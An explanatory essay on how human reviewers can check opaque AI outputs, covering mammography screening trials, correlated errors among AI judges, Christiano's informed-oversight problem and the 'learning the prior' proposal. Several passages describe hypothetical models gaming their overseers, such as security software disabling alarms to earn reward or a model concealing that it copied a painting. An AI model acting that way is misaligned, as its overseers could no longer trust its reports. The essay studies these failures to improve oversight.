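# How People Can Check an Opaque AI Model's Outputs by Their Own Reasoning

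## What counts as an independent human check

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question or an X-ray image, into an output, such as an answer or a diagnosis. Developers train it on data instead of writing out the rules it follows, and the finished program often works very well without anyone being able to see why. In an independent human check, a person, called the reviewer, uses evidence and their own reasoning to decide whether an output is right, without simply trusting the model.

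Breast cancer screening is a familiar example that shows most of the difficulties. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that European guidelines recommend that two people read each mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, but that several countries struggle to keep this up because they have too few experienced radiologists. Hospitals therefore have a reason to want software that reads the images too. If such a program marks a woman's mammogram as clear, somebody has to decide whether to believe it.

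### How a model becomes opaque

To build a program like this, developers collect a large number of old mammograms along with what doctors later found in each patient. The model consists of layers of small calculating units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its "weight". The model's early guesses are worthless, but each time a guess is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this across the whole collection. Developers don't choose the patterns the model comes to respond to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in an image model, the first layers come to respond to simple things like edges, and deeper layers combine these into complex patterns.

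Developers train language models by the same process on a far larger scale. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months. In post-training, they refine it on narrower data and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct.

Anyone who has a model's finished weights can print them out, but the printout is billions of numbers. In an ordinary network, each unit connects to thousands of others and most units seem to do several unrelated jobs, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), so no single number can be identified as the reason for an output. The paper traces the complete mechanism behind one small skill, closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark, but this required training special models with nearly all the weights forced to zero. Those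 models are much smaller than the leading ones, and large parts of them remain unexplained.

An *opaque model* is one whose outputs nobody can trace, by reading the model, to reasons a person can follow. A model can be opaque even if it writes out its reasoning before it answers, as many recent models do. OpenAI finds this text useful for monitoring but calls full reliance on it brittle, and Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite earlier findings that it often fails to reflect the process that produced the answer.

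### Redo the work, test the reasons, or trust the record

A radiologist can check the program's "clear" most directly by reading the mammogram without considering the program's result, then comparing the two. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, that worked roughly like this. Two radiologists read each image without seeing the software's result, and the software served as a third reader. If its risk score passed a set level, the image went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it.

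Redoing the work is plainly independent judgement, but it takes as much work as having no model at all, and it is only possible for tasks the reviewer could already do. It is also fallible. Germany's screening programme detected only about 70 to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading.

The radiologist can sometimes do less checking if the program gives a reason for its answer, such as that a faint shadow was already there two years ago and has not grown. The radiologist can look at the older image to confirm this. If the shadow is old and stable, that is evidence about the patient, even if it isn't what led the program to its answer. But this check can miss anything the explanation leaves out, such as a second shadow.

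Testing a model's reasons counts as independent judgement because the person examines the evidence themselves. A radiologist who only reads the explanation and finds it sensible is still relying on the model. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) measures this difference on a scale. A result scores 0 if people accept its important claims solely on the AI's assurance. It scores 3 once the core justification no longer needs the AI and the evidence is available to inspect, and 4 when a suitable reviewer or test has inspected it without the AI. Independent judgement becomes possible at about 3.

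The remaining option is to trust the program because programs like it have done well. Mammography software has a decent record to point to. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, radiologists working with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%, as Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common. (The record belongs to software and radiologists together, so it is weaker support for the software alone.)

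Philosophers have a serious argument for relying on records like this. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* summarises one version, on which researchers may believe an AI system's results because the process that produced them is right most of the time. On a stronger version, which Lange (2025) discusses but rejects in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, you should replace your own reasons with the verdict of a source that reliably outperforms you, because mixing the two will on average make you less accurate. Lange objects that the source may have missed something you know, and that an AI system gives few of the signs, such as hesitation, that let people notice when a question is beyond a human expert's expertise. Lange would have users defer by default but count the output as one reason among others. They should stop deferring when the case falls outside the system's tested domain,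 when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have evidence the system plausibly never considered, such as a radiologist's knowledge that the patient had surgery on the same breast last year.

The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 sets a similar rule for lawyers. How much they must verify AI output depends on the tool and the task, and they may verify less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results (*From Process to Evidence*, 2026).

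A model's good record can make it reasonable to trust an output, but relying on that record is not an independent judgement of the output. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported screening missed about one cancer in five, and these were diagnosed before the next screening round. A radiologist who relied on the model's record would accept a "clear" result on those images as readily as on healthy ones.

### Unaided review, assisted review and automated checks

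Hardly anyone reviews anything without a computer, so it is useful to distinguish checks by what the computer does. A review is *unaided* if no AI interprets the evidence for the reviewer. In an unaided review of a mammogram, software may still store the image, enlarge it and fetch the patient's earlier images. The review is *assisted* if AI interprets some of the evidence, for example by circling a suspicious region or summarising the patient's history. In an *automated check*, the machine gives the verdict itself. Automated checks include test suites, which run a program on fixed examples; proof checkers, which go through a formal proof step by step; and AI judges, which are models that grade the output of other models.

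By this standard, the first readings in ScreenTrustCAD were unaided. The radiologists in MASAI did assisted review, because the software gave them decision support. MASAI also automated part of the process by using the software's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each image.

Fetching records can involve interpreting them. A program that brings up all of a patient's earlier mammograms only fetches them, but if it brings up just the three "relevant" ones, it has also filtered them by relevance, and the reviewer never sees the ones it left out.

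US law exempts software that gives recommendations to doctors from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the doctor can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and so need not rely mainly on it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says the doctor should get a plain account of the method, the results of validation studies, and a description of the data good enough to judge whether the people in it resemble the doctor's own patients. The output should also flag missing or unexpected inputs for the current patient. In the agency's view, software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis. Software that reads mammograms cannot qualify for the exemption, because a separate condition excludes software that analyses medical images.

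The exemption covers some programs that interpret evidence, such as one that suggests a diagnosis from symptoms and laboratory values. A doctor who checks that suggestion against the patient's chart is doing assisted review, and may still reach an independent judgement. In other cases, a person's signature adds very little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work or lacks the authority to stop it.

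### Why anyone wants a person's verdict

The obvious cheap substitute for a human reviewer is a second AI, or a whole panel of them. The trouble is that AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated error* is the name for this, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured it with nine models from seven developers. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people each had already labelled. Kohli then used a standard formula from survey statistics to work out how many independent votes the panel was worth:

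effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if φ is 0, and as only one if φ is 1. The measured φ was 0.391, which gives 2.18 independent votes. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

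Mixing judges from different developers barely helped, and the most correlated pair came from different companies. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kind of task. That comparison somewhat overstates the human advantage, because the benchmark defines the right answer as the human majority's and so can't count mistakes that most people share. The low figure for AI judges is harder to attribute to this bias, because it was 1.99 on another benchmark whose answers don't depend on a human vote.

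*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that an AI judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models weaker than itself. Errors are still correlated in newer models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined how three current language models graded the items on which a grading model, Jev, had made its most confident errors. The language models gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

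A review by a second model is still better than none. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model plus one by a different model found 56.7%, which still left more than four in ten undetected. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

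People also want somebody to answer for the decision, and a more accurate checker does not meet that need. If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can hold an identified, licensed person to account. When software makes the decision, Sánchez observes, responsibility is spread across developers, the hospitals that deploy it and the staff who use it. Lawyers must review and certify a filing before it goes to court, whatever tool drafted it.

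AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as browsers and code editors. Public documents on these agents say little about who checks their work. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) surveyed 63 such documents, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other items such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. It counted a checker as independent if it was separate from the component that acted or used meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model again did not automatically qualify. Forty documents made clear which tools the agent could act through, but only four clearly showed an independent validator. Another 36 described some kind of check without making clear whether it was independent, and most of the rest were too vague to classify.

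The survey covers only what outsiders can see, so some of these systems may have unpublished controls. But it did not require the independent checker to be human, so fewer than four systems may have an independent human check. One person did the coding, on a sample chosen for its detail.

### The case for automated checks

There is a good argument that the discussion so far undersells machine graders, partly because they cost so little. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, Jev graded 5,003 items for about six cents, and the most expensive of the three language models in the main comparison cost around $20. The study includes no price for human graders, but a person spending one minute on each item would need more than 80 hours.

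Machines are also more consistent than people, whose attention declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Software of the kind that reads mammograms gives the same output for the same image every time. Sometimes human review isn't needed. In a trial with 900 people with diabetes, which Sánchez also covers, an autonomous system screened for eye disease without a specialist reading the images, and met the accuracy targets set in advance. Nor does adding a person reliably help. In the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis in Sánchez's review, GPT-4 alone scored 92% and physicians with access to it scored 76%.

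AI judges can also be stricter than people. On six of the seven sets of material that Rao and Callison-Burch graded on a scale, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks on average than the human raters did. Stricter marks are not necessarily more accurate. On essays by language learners, these four judges matched the human mark between 13% and 30% of the time, while human raters matched one another 51% of the time. (A second grading model, Perplexity's Decider, did about as well as the raters.) Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since software that misses a certain kind of tumour will miss it in every patient who has one.

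The argument from cost and consistency is strongest where mistakes are small and easy to undo, and few advocates of human review dispute that. Shi and DiFranzo would leave low-stakes, reversible steps to automated checks and require a more independent check where the consequences are serious. A wrong "clear" on a mammogram is serious because it can send a woman with cancer home until the next screening round.

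## What the reviewer must know about the model and its training data

A radiologist who doubts a model's "clear" result can look at the mammogram, which contains most of what matters. Many outputs come with no comparable evidence. Their quality depends on information the model has and the reviewer lacks, and examining the output more closely doesn't reveal it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, called this the problem of *informed oversight*: how can a reviewer know enough about how an output was produced to judge it properly?

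Christiano asked this because post-training rewards outputs that people prefer. If reviewers consistently miss some kind of fault, post-training can reward the model for producing it.

### A painting that may be a copy

Suppose someone asks a model for an original work of art and gets a good painting. Its originality depends on which earlier works went into it, and the painting doesn't show that. It may closely follow an obscure picture that was in the training data but that the reviewer has never seen. This problem can arise whenever the model's weights hold information about such a picture and the output depends on it, even if the model doesn't know the picture in any fuller sense.

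How hard this is depends on where the model got the picture. If the model searched a database while working, the reviewer can check the record of which works it retrieved. If it memorised the picture during training, no such record exists, and the reviewer needs a way to trace the output back to the training data.

Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* uses a written version of the example. A model has to write an original critical essay using the books in a library, and the reviewer has time to read only a few of them. Saunders proposes that the reviewer compare the essay with a random selection of books and, if there is copying, penalize the model in inverse proportion to the chance of catching it.

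Say the library has a million books, the reviewer can read 100, and the model copied from one. The chance of catching it is 1 in 10,000. If an essay that passes earns 1 point, a penalty of 10,000 points is just enough to make copying a losing strategy:

0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 10,000 = −0.0001

A check that catches only one in 10,000 copied essays could discourage plagiarism in training, but it hardly helps a reviewer judge a particular essay. Nearly every copied essay would pass, so passing is almost no evidence that an essay is original.

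Saunders also found side effects. A model that hasn't seen the whole library can't rule out that its essay resembles a book in it, so it would avoid Shakespeare, the subject of many books, and write about an obscure blog post instead. It would also favour work in which any faults would be hard to detect. To set the penalty, the reviewer also has to know the chance of detection, which is rarely easy to work out.

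### The puzzle of the function O

A reviewer with unlimited patience could settle the plagiarism question by reading every book. Patience does not help with the next puzzle, which *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) poses using a "one-way" function called O. Anyone can compute O quickly, but nobody has a practical way to run it backwards. SHA-256, a standard function in computer security that turns any input into a string of 256 zeros and ones, is thought to be one-way.

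The model must produce a 256-bit string y. The only rule is that y must not be the result of putting 111 in front of a short string x (say, 100 bits or fewer) and applying O. In symbols, y ≠ O(111x) for every short x.

1. The intended method is to choose all 256 bits at random. There are about 2^101 short strings, so at most that many outputs break the rule, out of 2^256 possible ones. A random choice will practically never hit one of them.
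2. The shortcut is to choose a random x, compute O(111x) and hand that over. This breaks the rule every time.
3. The reviewer receives y and nothing else. Strings from either method look like random noise. To be sure that y obeys the rule, the reviewer would have to try every short x, and a machine that tried a trillion a second would need about 80 billion years.
4. The reviewer therefore has to give both kinds of string the same mark. A high mark rewards cheating, and a low mark punishes a model that did as it was told.

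The missing information, x, is at most 100 bits long. If the reviewer had x, a single computation would expose the cheat, but only the model has x.

Reversing the rule makes the puzzle much easier. If the model must produce a string y that *is* O(111x) for some x, the intended method is to choose an x and compute y, and the shortcut is to write down random bits. The reviewer can't tell the two apart from y alone but can ask for x, which only a model that used the intended method can supply.

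A comment beneath Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same article, explains the difference. When the rule asks for a string of the special kind, there is a short proof that an output is good, and the model gains by revealing it. The model has no such incentive when the rule forbids these strings, because the only short proof is then that an output is bad. Realistic cases have arguments for and against an output, so the hard part is getting the model to reveal the arguments against it.

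Checking whether a painting is original is closer to the hard version of the problem, because no single document can prove that it copies nothing, even though one old picture can prove that it is a copy.

### How good the reviewer's estimate has to be

The article by jessicat also gives a condition for adequate oversight. Call the true value of an output U(y) and the reviewer's mark B(y). The reviewer's mark must be an "efficient" estimate relative to the model, which means that the model can't predict which way the mark will be wrong. One way to write this is:

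E[U(y) − B(y)] = 0, for every output y the model could give

E is the average, calculated from all the information the model has. In plain terms, the reviewer's estimate of an output's value has to be at least as good as the model's.

Suppose a reviewer correctly gives an original painting a mark of 6. A copy of a forgotten masterpiece looks better, so the reviewer gives it 9, but anyone who knew its source would give it 1. The model has that information, so the error of 8 points is predictable, and training on these marks pushes the model towards copying. If the reviewer learns about the masterpiece, the copy's mark falls to 1 and training no longer favours copying.

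Being clever does not guarantee that a reviewer meets the condition. Suppose a model solves a sudoku that has many possible solutions but outputs only some of the squares. A reviewer who is better at sudoku than the model can find other solutions, but most of them don't match those squares. The reviewer may therefore be unable to tell whether the squares belong to any full solution, though the model's full solution would show that they do. In the puzzle with O, a reviewer who was a thousand times faster would still need 80 million years.

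Another of jessicat's examples is a picture of a cat that may contain a hidden message. In all of these cases, the model took a particular step to reach its answer, and even an intelligent reviewer has no reason to think of that step.

jessicat notes that a reviewer who is shown the model's thinking along with its answer would have to understand how the model works inside. Christiano's requirement is a bit narrower, in that the reviewer needs the facts the model knows but not a full understanding of everything it does. *Towards formalizing universality* tries to make this requirement exact by defining what it would take for a question-answering system to be better informed than any particular simpler computation.

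Even adequate oversight misses some errors, because it compares the reviewer with the model rather than with the truth. If neither can detect a tumour, the reviewer's estimate is as good as the model's, but the cancer goes undiagnosed. Asking the model about its weak points won't fix this. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves, within a formal framework for observers, that an observer can't discover its own blind spots from what it perceives. If two cases look the same to it when it sees them separately, it will report the same thing about both. It can learn that they differ only from another observer that can tell them apart.

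### Why not approve only what you understand?

An online exchange between Christiano and a reader is probably the clearest account of why the problem is hard. The reader proposed a seemingly easy solution, which is to reject an output if you can't see why it is good.

Christiano's first answer was that some actions work well for reasons that are very difficult to discover, and a reviewer with this policy could never use them. Elsewhere he gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics nobody can follow. You can build the accelerator and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of designs.

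The reader replied that the reviewer could approve such an action because it visibly works. Christiano thinks this brings back the original problem, since the model may have information showing that the action only appears to work. For example, software that guards a computer network might earn a reward whenever the owner concludes that no attack took place. It could earn that reward by stopping attacks or by disabling the alarms, since the owner would see no sign of an attack in either case.

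Christiano then questioned what it would mean to accept only actions we understand. Any real action has many consequences that the reviewer understands and many that nobody does, so a reviewer who rejected every action with unexplained consequences would reject everything. I think this point is decisive because, with the painting, the reviewer may follow every brushstroke and never find anything confusing enough to justify a rejection.

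The reader suggested that the reviewer instead ask how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. Christiano answered that people who make sophisticated decisions usually understand why those decisions work, unless they get unlucky or find the idea through a very powerful search. Training is such a search, and it selects for whatever the reviewer will approve of. The reader fairly objected that people fool themselves too, for example by repeating a security measure that only seemed to work because the alarm was faulty. Christiano had already granted that people often rely on "it worked before", that they can't avoid such reasoning, and that it carries the same risk.

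Asking the model to explain itself is of limited help, because the reviewer sometimes needs to hear why an action is *bad*. Christiano had suggested rewarding a model for informative explanations as well as for the action itself. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this fails when a good explanation would lower the action's score. If a model gains 2 points for admitting that it copied a painting but loses 8 points for plagiarism, it scores higher by not admitting it.

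The reader also suggested giving the reviewer the training data, since the model has absorbed all of it while the reviewer approaches each output with the same fixed knowledge. Christiano agreed that this is a reason to think the problem isn't obviously impossible, but denied that it solves the problem. A person given such a huge archive might not find the patterns that the model found. For the data to be much use, somebody has to write down what can be learned from it in a form that people can use in their own reasoning.

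### Five questions to ask about an output

The following checklist is derived from these examples and some recent work on AI agents, and is not a published standard. Each question is listed with the kind of error a reviewer is likely to miss without knowing the answer.

1. *What has the model learned that the reviewer hasn't?* Without this, the reviewer can miss an answer that rests on a pattern which held in the training data and doesn't hold here. Suppose most of the cancers in a collection of mammograms came from one hospital, whose scanner leaves a faint mark on its images. A model could come to treat the mark as a sign of cancer. A radiologist who knew this would put little weight on a "clear" from any other hospital.

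2. *What did the output draw on?* The error here is copying, as with the painting, but there is also a less obvious one. If a model takes a false claim from an article and the reviewer confirms the claim by finding the same article, the check looks independent and adds nothing.

3. *How did the model produce it?* A reviewer who doesn't know this can't distinguish proper work from a shortcut with the same visible result. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. When oversight failed, it wasn't from inactivity. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and sometimes they misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A record of what the agent did and skipped might have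 told them where to look, though that is an inference from the study and not one of its findings.

4. *What did training reward?* The reviewer otherwise risks mistaking an output that is good at winning approval for one that is good at the task. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts as having learned "the supervisor, not the task". It applies the same distinction to the summaries that agents write of their own work. Some only secure approval, and others actually improve the supervisor's understanding of what happened. If training rewarded code for passing tests, a reviewer should spend less time on the tests and more on whatever they don't cover.

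5. *What context did the model have?* The model may have seen something the reviewer hasn't. In an example from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), a chief executive with no technical background supervises a coding agent that proposes to restructure the company's login software. The agent has inspected the code and found a hidden timing fault that the change will expose. The executive can't inspect the code, and will find out when customers can't log in. The gap can also run the other way, when a model gives a sensible answer to the file it received and the file left out last year's operation.

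*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers had to make decisions with limited information about the agents they supervised. One participant was "not even sure" what reasoning the agents were using, and others didn't know what happened to the data they passed to the agents.

A reviewer can also get an answer without being able to check it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* distinguishes reasons that a third party can read, reasons that come with a statement of what would overturn them, and reasons that someone can check against what the agent does. The chief executive could read the agent's account of the timing fault and ask what would prove it wrong, but would need an engineer to confirm it.

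### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is a legal counterpart to this checklist. It requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for selecting job applicants, to give instructions to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The table compares the checklist's five questions with the wording on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026.

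| Question | Nearest duty in Article 13 | What the reviewer may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| What the model learned | Describe its capabilities, limitations and expected accuracy | The patterns behind a particular answer |
| What the output drew on | Give relevant information about the training data, "when appropriate" | Which of the data influenced this output |
| How the model produced it | Describe any technical means of explaining outputs, "where applicable" | An explanation, if the system has no means of giving one |
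| What training rewarded | None by name | Any account of it |
| What context it had | Specify the input data, "when appropriate", and describe how to read the logs, "where relevant" | Inputs that the logs don't record |

Most of these duties concern the system in general rather than the single output that most of the checklist covers. A recruiter could learn that a program is 90% accurate, and on which groups it performs worse, without finding out why it rejected a particular applicant. The duty on training data is limited, because the article requires specifications of the input data "or" other relevant information about the data sets, and only when appropriate.

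According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.14*, a summary for compliance staff, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

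These rules address an earlier complaint in this field that the human in the loop often has no power to stop anything. They are less specific about what that person should know. A demanding reading of "interpret its output correctly" could cover much of the checklist, and technical standards may eventually spell out what the phrase requires.

Providers may not have the information to pass on. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank to examine hiring software built on another company's language model. The company that builds the hiring software is responsible for complying with the Act but depends on the language model's developer for technical details. Punzi and colleagues conclude that gaps in those details make compliance harder to prove and can make it hard for the employer to oversee the system. Openly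 published models don't fully solve this, because people who obtain the weights may still be unable to interpret them.

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

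The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also relaxed a duty that affects reviewers. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge.

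## Writing down what the training data teaches so that a person can reason from it

In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) proposes giving the reviewer a few pages of text in place of the whole training data. These *written assumptions*, which Christiano calls Z, set out what can be learned from the data in a form a person can use to make predictions. The hard part is finding the right text when nobody has read the data.

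Christiano worried about how models handle cases unlike their training data. Many rules fit the same examples, and the training algorithm selects one for reasons that have little to do with whether the rule is sensible, such as how easily small changes to the weights lead to it. In statistics, a *prior* is how plausible each hypothesis is before you look at the data. A neural network in effect has a prior too, which Christiano calls somewhat strange. This does little harm while new cases resemble the old ones, but when they don't, the network may apply a rule that no sensible person would have considered. The proposal is to use a *human prior* instead, meaning how plausible a person finds a set of assumptions before seeing the data.

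### From reading everything to reading a few pages

Suppose an organisation has a record of past forecasting questions and their outcomes, and wants forecasts for new questions about the coming years. Christiano starts with an easy version of this task and makes it harder.

1. Both sets are small. A person reads the whole record, learns what they can from it and forecasts each new question. This needs no AI.
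2. The record is still small, but there are a million new questions. The person reads the record and answers a random sample of the new questions. Developers train a model to predict what the person would say, and the model answers the rest. The person has already worked out what the past implies about the future, so the model only has to fill in more questions from the same pool.
3. The record has grown to billions of examples, so the person can't read that either. They get Z, take it as true and forecast from it. Z might contain a few methods for extending trends, some important background facts and estimates of various quantities.

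In the last version, a computer searches for Z. It scores each candidate on how plausible a person finds it and on how well a person who believed it would have predicted the outcomes in the record.

### The score

Call the training data D. It consists of pairs (x, y), where x is a question and y is the right answer. The search looks for the Z that maximises:

log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), summed over every pair (x, y) in D

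The score for a set of assumptions is how plausible they seemed at the start plus, for each example, how strongly a person relying on them would have expected the right answer.

| Part of the score | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Z | A candidate set of written assumptions | The search, possibly starting from people's suggestions |
| Prior(Z) | How plausible Z is before anyone looks at D | A person, or a model that has learned to predict the person's judgement |
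| f(y \| x, Z) | The probability that a person who takes Z as true would give to answer y | A model that imitates people, trained on a sample of their answers |
| y | The right answer | The training data |

Adding the logarithms of thousands of probabilities is more convenient than multiplying the probabilities themselves, which would give an unmanageably small number. A probability of 1 has a logarithm of 0 and smaller probabilities have negative logarithms, so every score is zero or negative, and the best score is the one closest to zero.

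*Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review of the proposal, derives this score from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs. Under this rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. So if the examples are independent, the Z with the highest score is the one the person would have found most probable after working through all of D.

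Each term in the sum concerns a single example, so the person sees one question at a time, along with Z, and says how likely each answer is if Z is true. Anything they could learn only by comparing examples must already be in Z. For instance, suppose a weather office's storm forecasts are usually 10% too low. The person couldn't tell this from a single forecast, but including "add 10% to storm forecasts" in Z would improve the score on hundreds of examples.

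People still can't work through billions of examples for each of many candidate Zs, so the score uses the imitator f. Developers train f to match what people say rather than the right answers. If they trained it on the right answers, it could store useful facts in its own weights, where nobody can read them. Since f only has to predict what a believer in Z would say, storing those facts would not improve its predictions, so they have to go into Z.

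Z can include uncertain claims. Christiano's example is that R0, the number of people one infected person goes on to infect, is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3.

### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI and explained it more simply in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. The scheme is also called *imitative generalisation* because people decide how the lessons of the data extend to new cases, and the model only imitates them.

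Barnes imagines people who have to label photographs of dogs by breed. They know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guidebook. They do have a collection of labelled photographs, in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. In the new photographs, some of the huskies are on grass. Here Z is a set of labelling instructions, and the work goes as follows:

1. People judge which of two sets of instructions is more plausible, and which of two labels is more likely if the instructions are right. Comparing is easier than stating a probability. Developers train models to imitate both kinds of judgement.
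2. A computer uses these models to search for the instructions with the highest score.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of instructions, people judge some of those too, and developers retrain the imitators to keep them accurate.
4. People use the winning instructions to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns from those labels to do the rest.

In Barnes's example, an ordinary network could easily learn that a picture with a lot of white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. This rule fits the training photographs as well as the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. The human prior breaks the tie in favor of the second, more sensible rule.

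The silly rule might fit slightly better, because a husky half hidden behind a tree is hard to recognise but the snow is still visible. It's less clear what happens then. In an invented example, the person gives "wolf-like dog" a log prior of −20 and "white pixels" a log prior of −40, using natural logarithms, so they find the sensible rule about 485 million times more plausible. Someone following "wolf-like dog" gives each correct label a probability of 0.95, and someone following "white pixels" gives it 0.97. Each picture therefore adds log 0.95 = −0.0513 to the score for "wolf-like dog" and log 0.97 = −0.0305 to the score for "white pixels".

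| Pictures | "Wolf-like dog" | "White pixels" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20.0 | −40.0 |
| 100 | −25.1 | −43.0 |
| 960 | −69.2 | −69.2 |
| 10,000 | −532.9 | −344.6 |

After 100 pictures the sensible rule is well ahead. After about 960 the white-pixel rule overtakes it, and from then on the gap keeps growing. The crossover comes from dividing the sensible rule's head start by what it loses on each picture:

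20 / (0.0513 − 0.0305) ≈ 960

(The unrounded logarithms give 960.)

A person's prior gives the good rule a fixed head start, while the evidence for the bad rule grows with every example. Doubling the head start to 40 points would only delay the crossover to 1,920 pictures. For the good rule to stay ahead through a billion pictures, the head start would have to be about 21 million points, and no one could seriously claim a prior that strong. The prior therefore gives lasting protection when the two rules fit the training data equally well, but if the bad rule fits even slightly better, enough data will outweigh the prior.

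All the pictures of huskies come from snowy places, so 960 of them provide very little evidence about huskies on grass. The score measures how well Z fits the training data and can't account for what that data leaves out. This weakens the argument that the switch is correct because a good reasoner should eventually give up a favourite theory that keeps predicting worse than its rival.

More varied data would help a lot. Suppose the collection includes a husky on grass, and someone following the white-pixel rule gives the right label a probability of only 0.01. That one picture lowers the rule's score by about 4.6 points, which cancels what the rule gains on nearly 220 ordinary pictures.

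A better Z would also help, such as "a husky is a large, wolf-like dog, and the ones in this collection are usually on snow", with a log prior of −30 and a probability of 0.97 for each label. Its score passes that of the plain wolf-like rule after about 480 pictures and always stays 10 points above that of the white-pixel rule. A person who reads it will also know to go by the dog when there is no snow. But the search has to find this version first, because the prior only affects the scores of sentences that have been proposed.

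Even when the prior fails and the white-pixel rule wins, the winning Z is written in plain words, so a reviewer can read that huskies are pictures with a lot of white in them and object. In an ordinary network, the same rule would be hidden in the weights, where the reviewer couldn't read it.

A reviewer could also use Z to check a separate opaque model trained on the same data. They would read the instructions, look at the photograph, choose a label and compare it with the model's. They couldn't use Z to find out what that model had learned, because two learners can learn different things from the same data. If the labels differed, the reviewer would have a reason to look more closely at the photograph, but wouldn't know from the disagreement alone which label was right.

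### Are people's priors good enough?

One reader of Barnes's account objected that people are very bad at judging the plausibility of even simple statements, and that this is the main reason we need science. Barnes agreed that people aren't necessarily good at it, but replied that nothing better is available, and that if people with good assistance came to think a network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. Barnes added that science is mostly collecting more data, and that scientists still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit the data.

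The best prior available may still not be good enough. If the training data are plentiful and varied, they soon outweigh a poor prior. A poor prior does the most harm when the data can't show which of two rules is right and the rules disagree about new cases, which is the situation the scheme was designed for.

Some experimental evidence suggests that human priors contain useful information. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, built a small system that weighs hypotheses written in English by a prior and by their fit to examples. In one test, people saw a few numbers from a hidden concept and judged whether other numbers belonged to it. If they saw only 16, the concept could be square numbers, powers of two or even "97 and 16", which fits the example but which hardly anyone would guess. In a harder test, 1,596 people had learned 112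 concepts about coloured shapes, such as "the largest blue one". With a prior fitted to human judgements, the system explained 81% of the variation in people's answers and came within 3% of their accuracy. The fitted prior was critical in this test, because the probabilities that a standard language model assigns to sentences depended too much on wording and too little on meaning.

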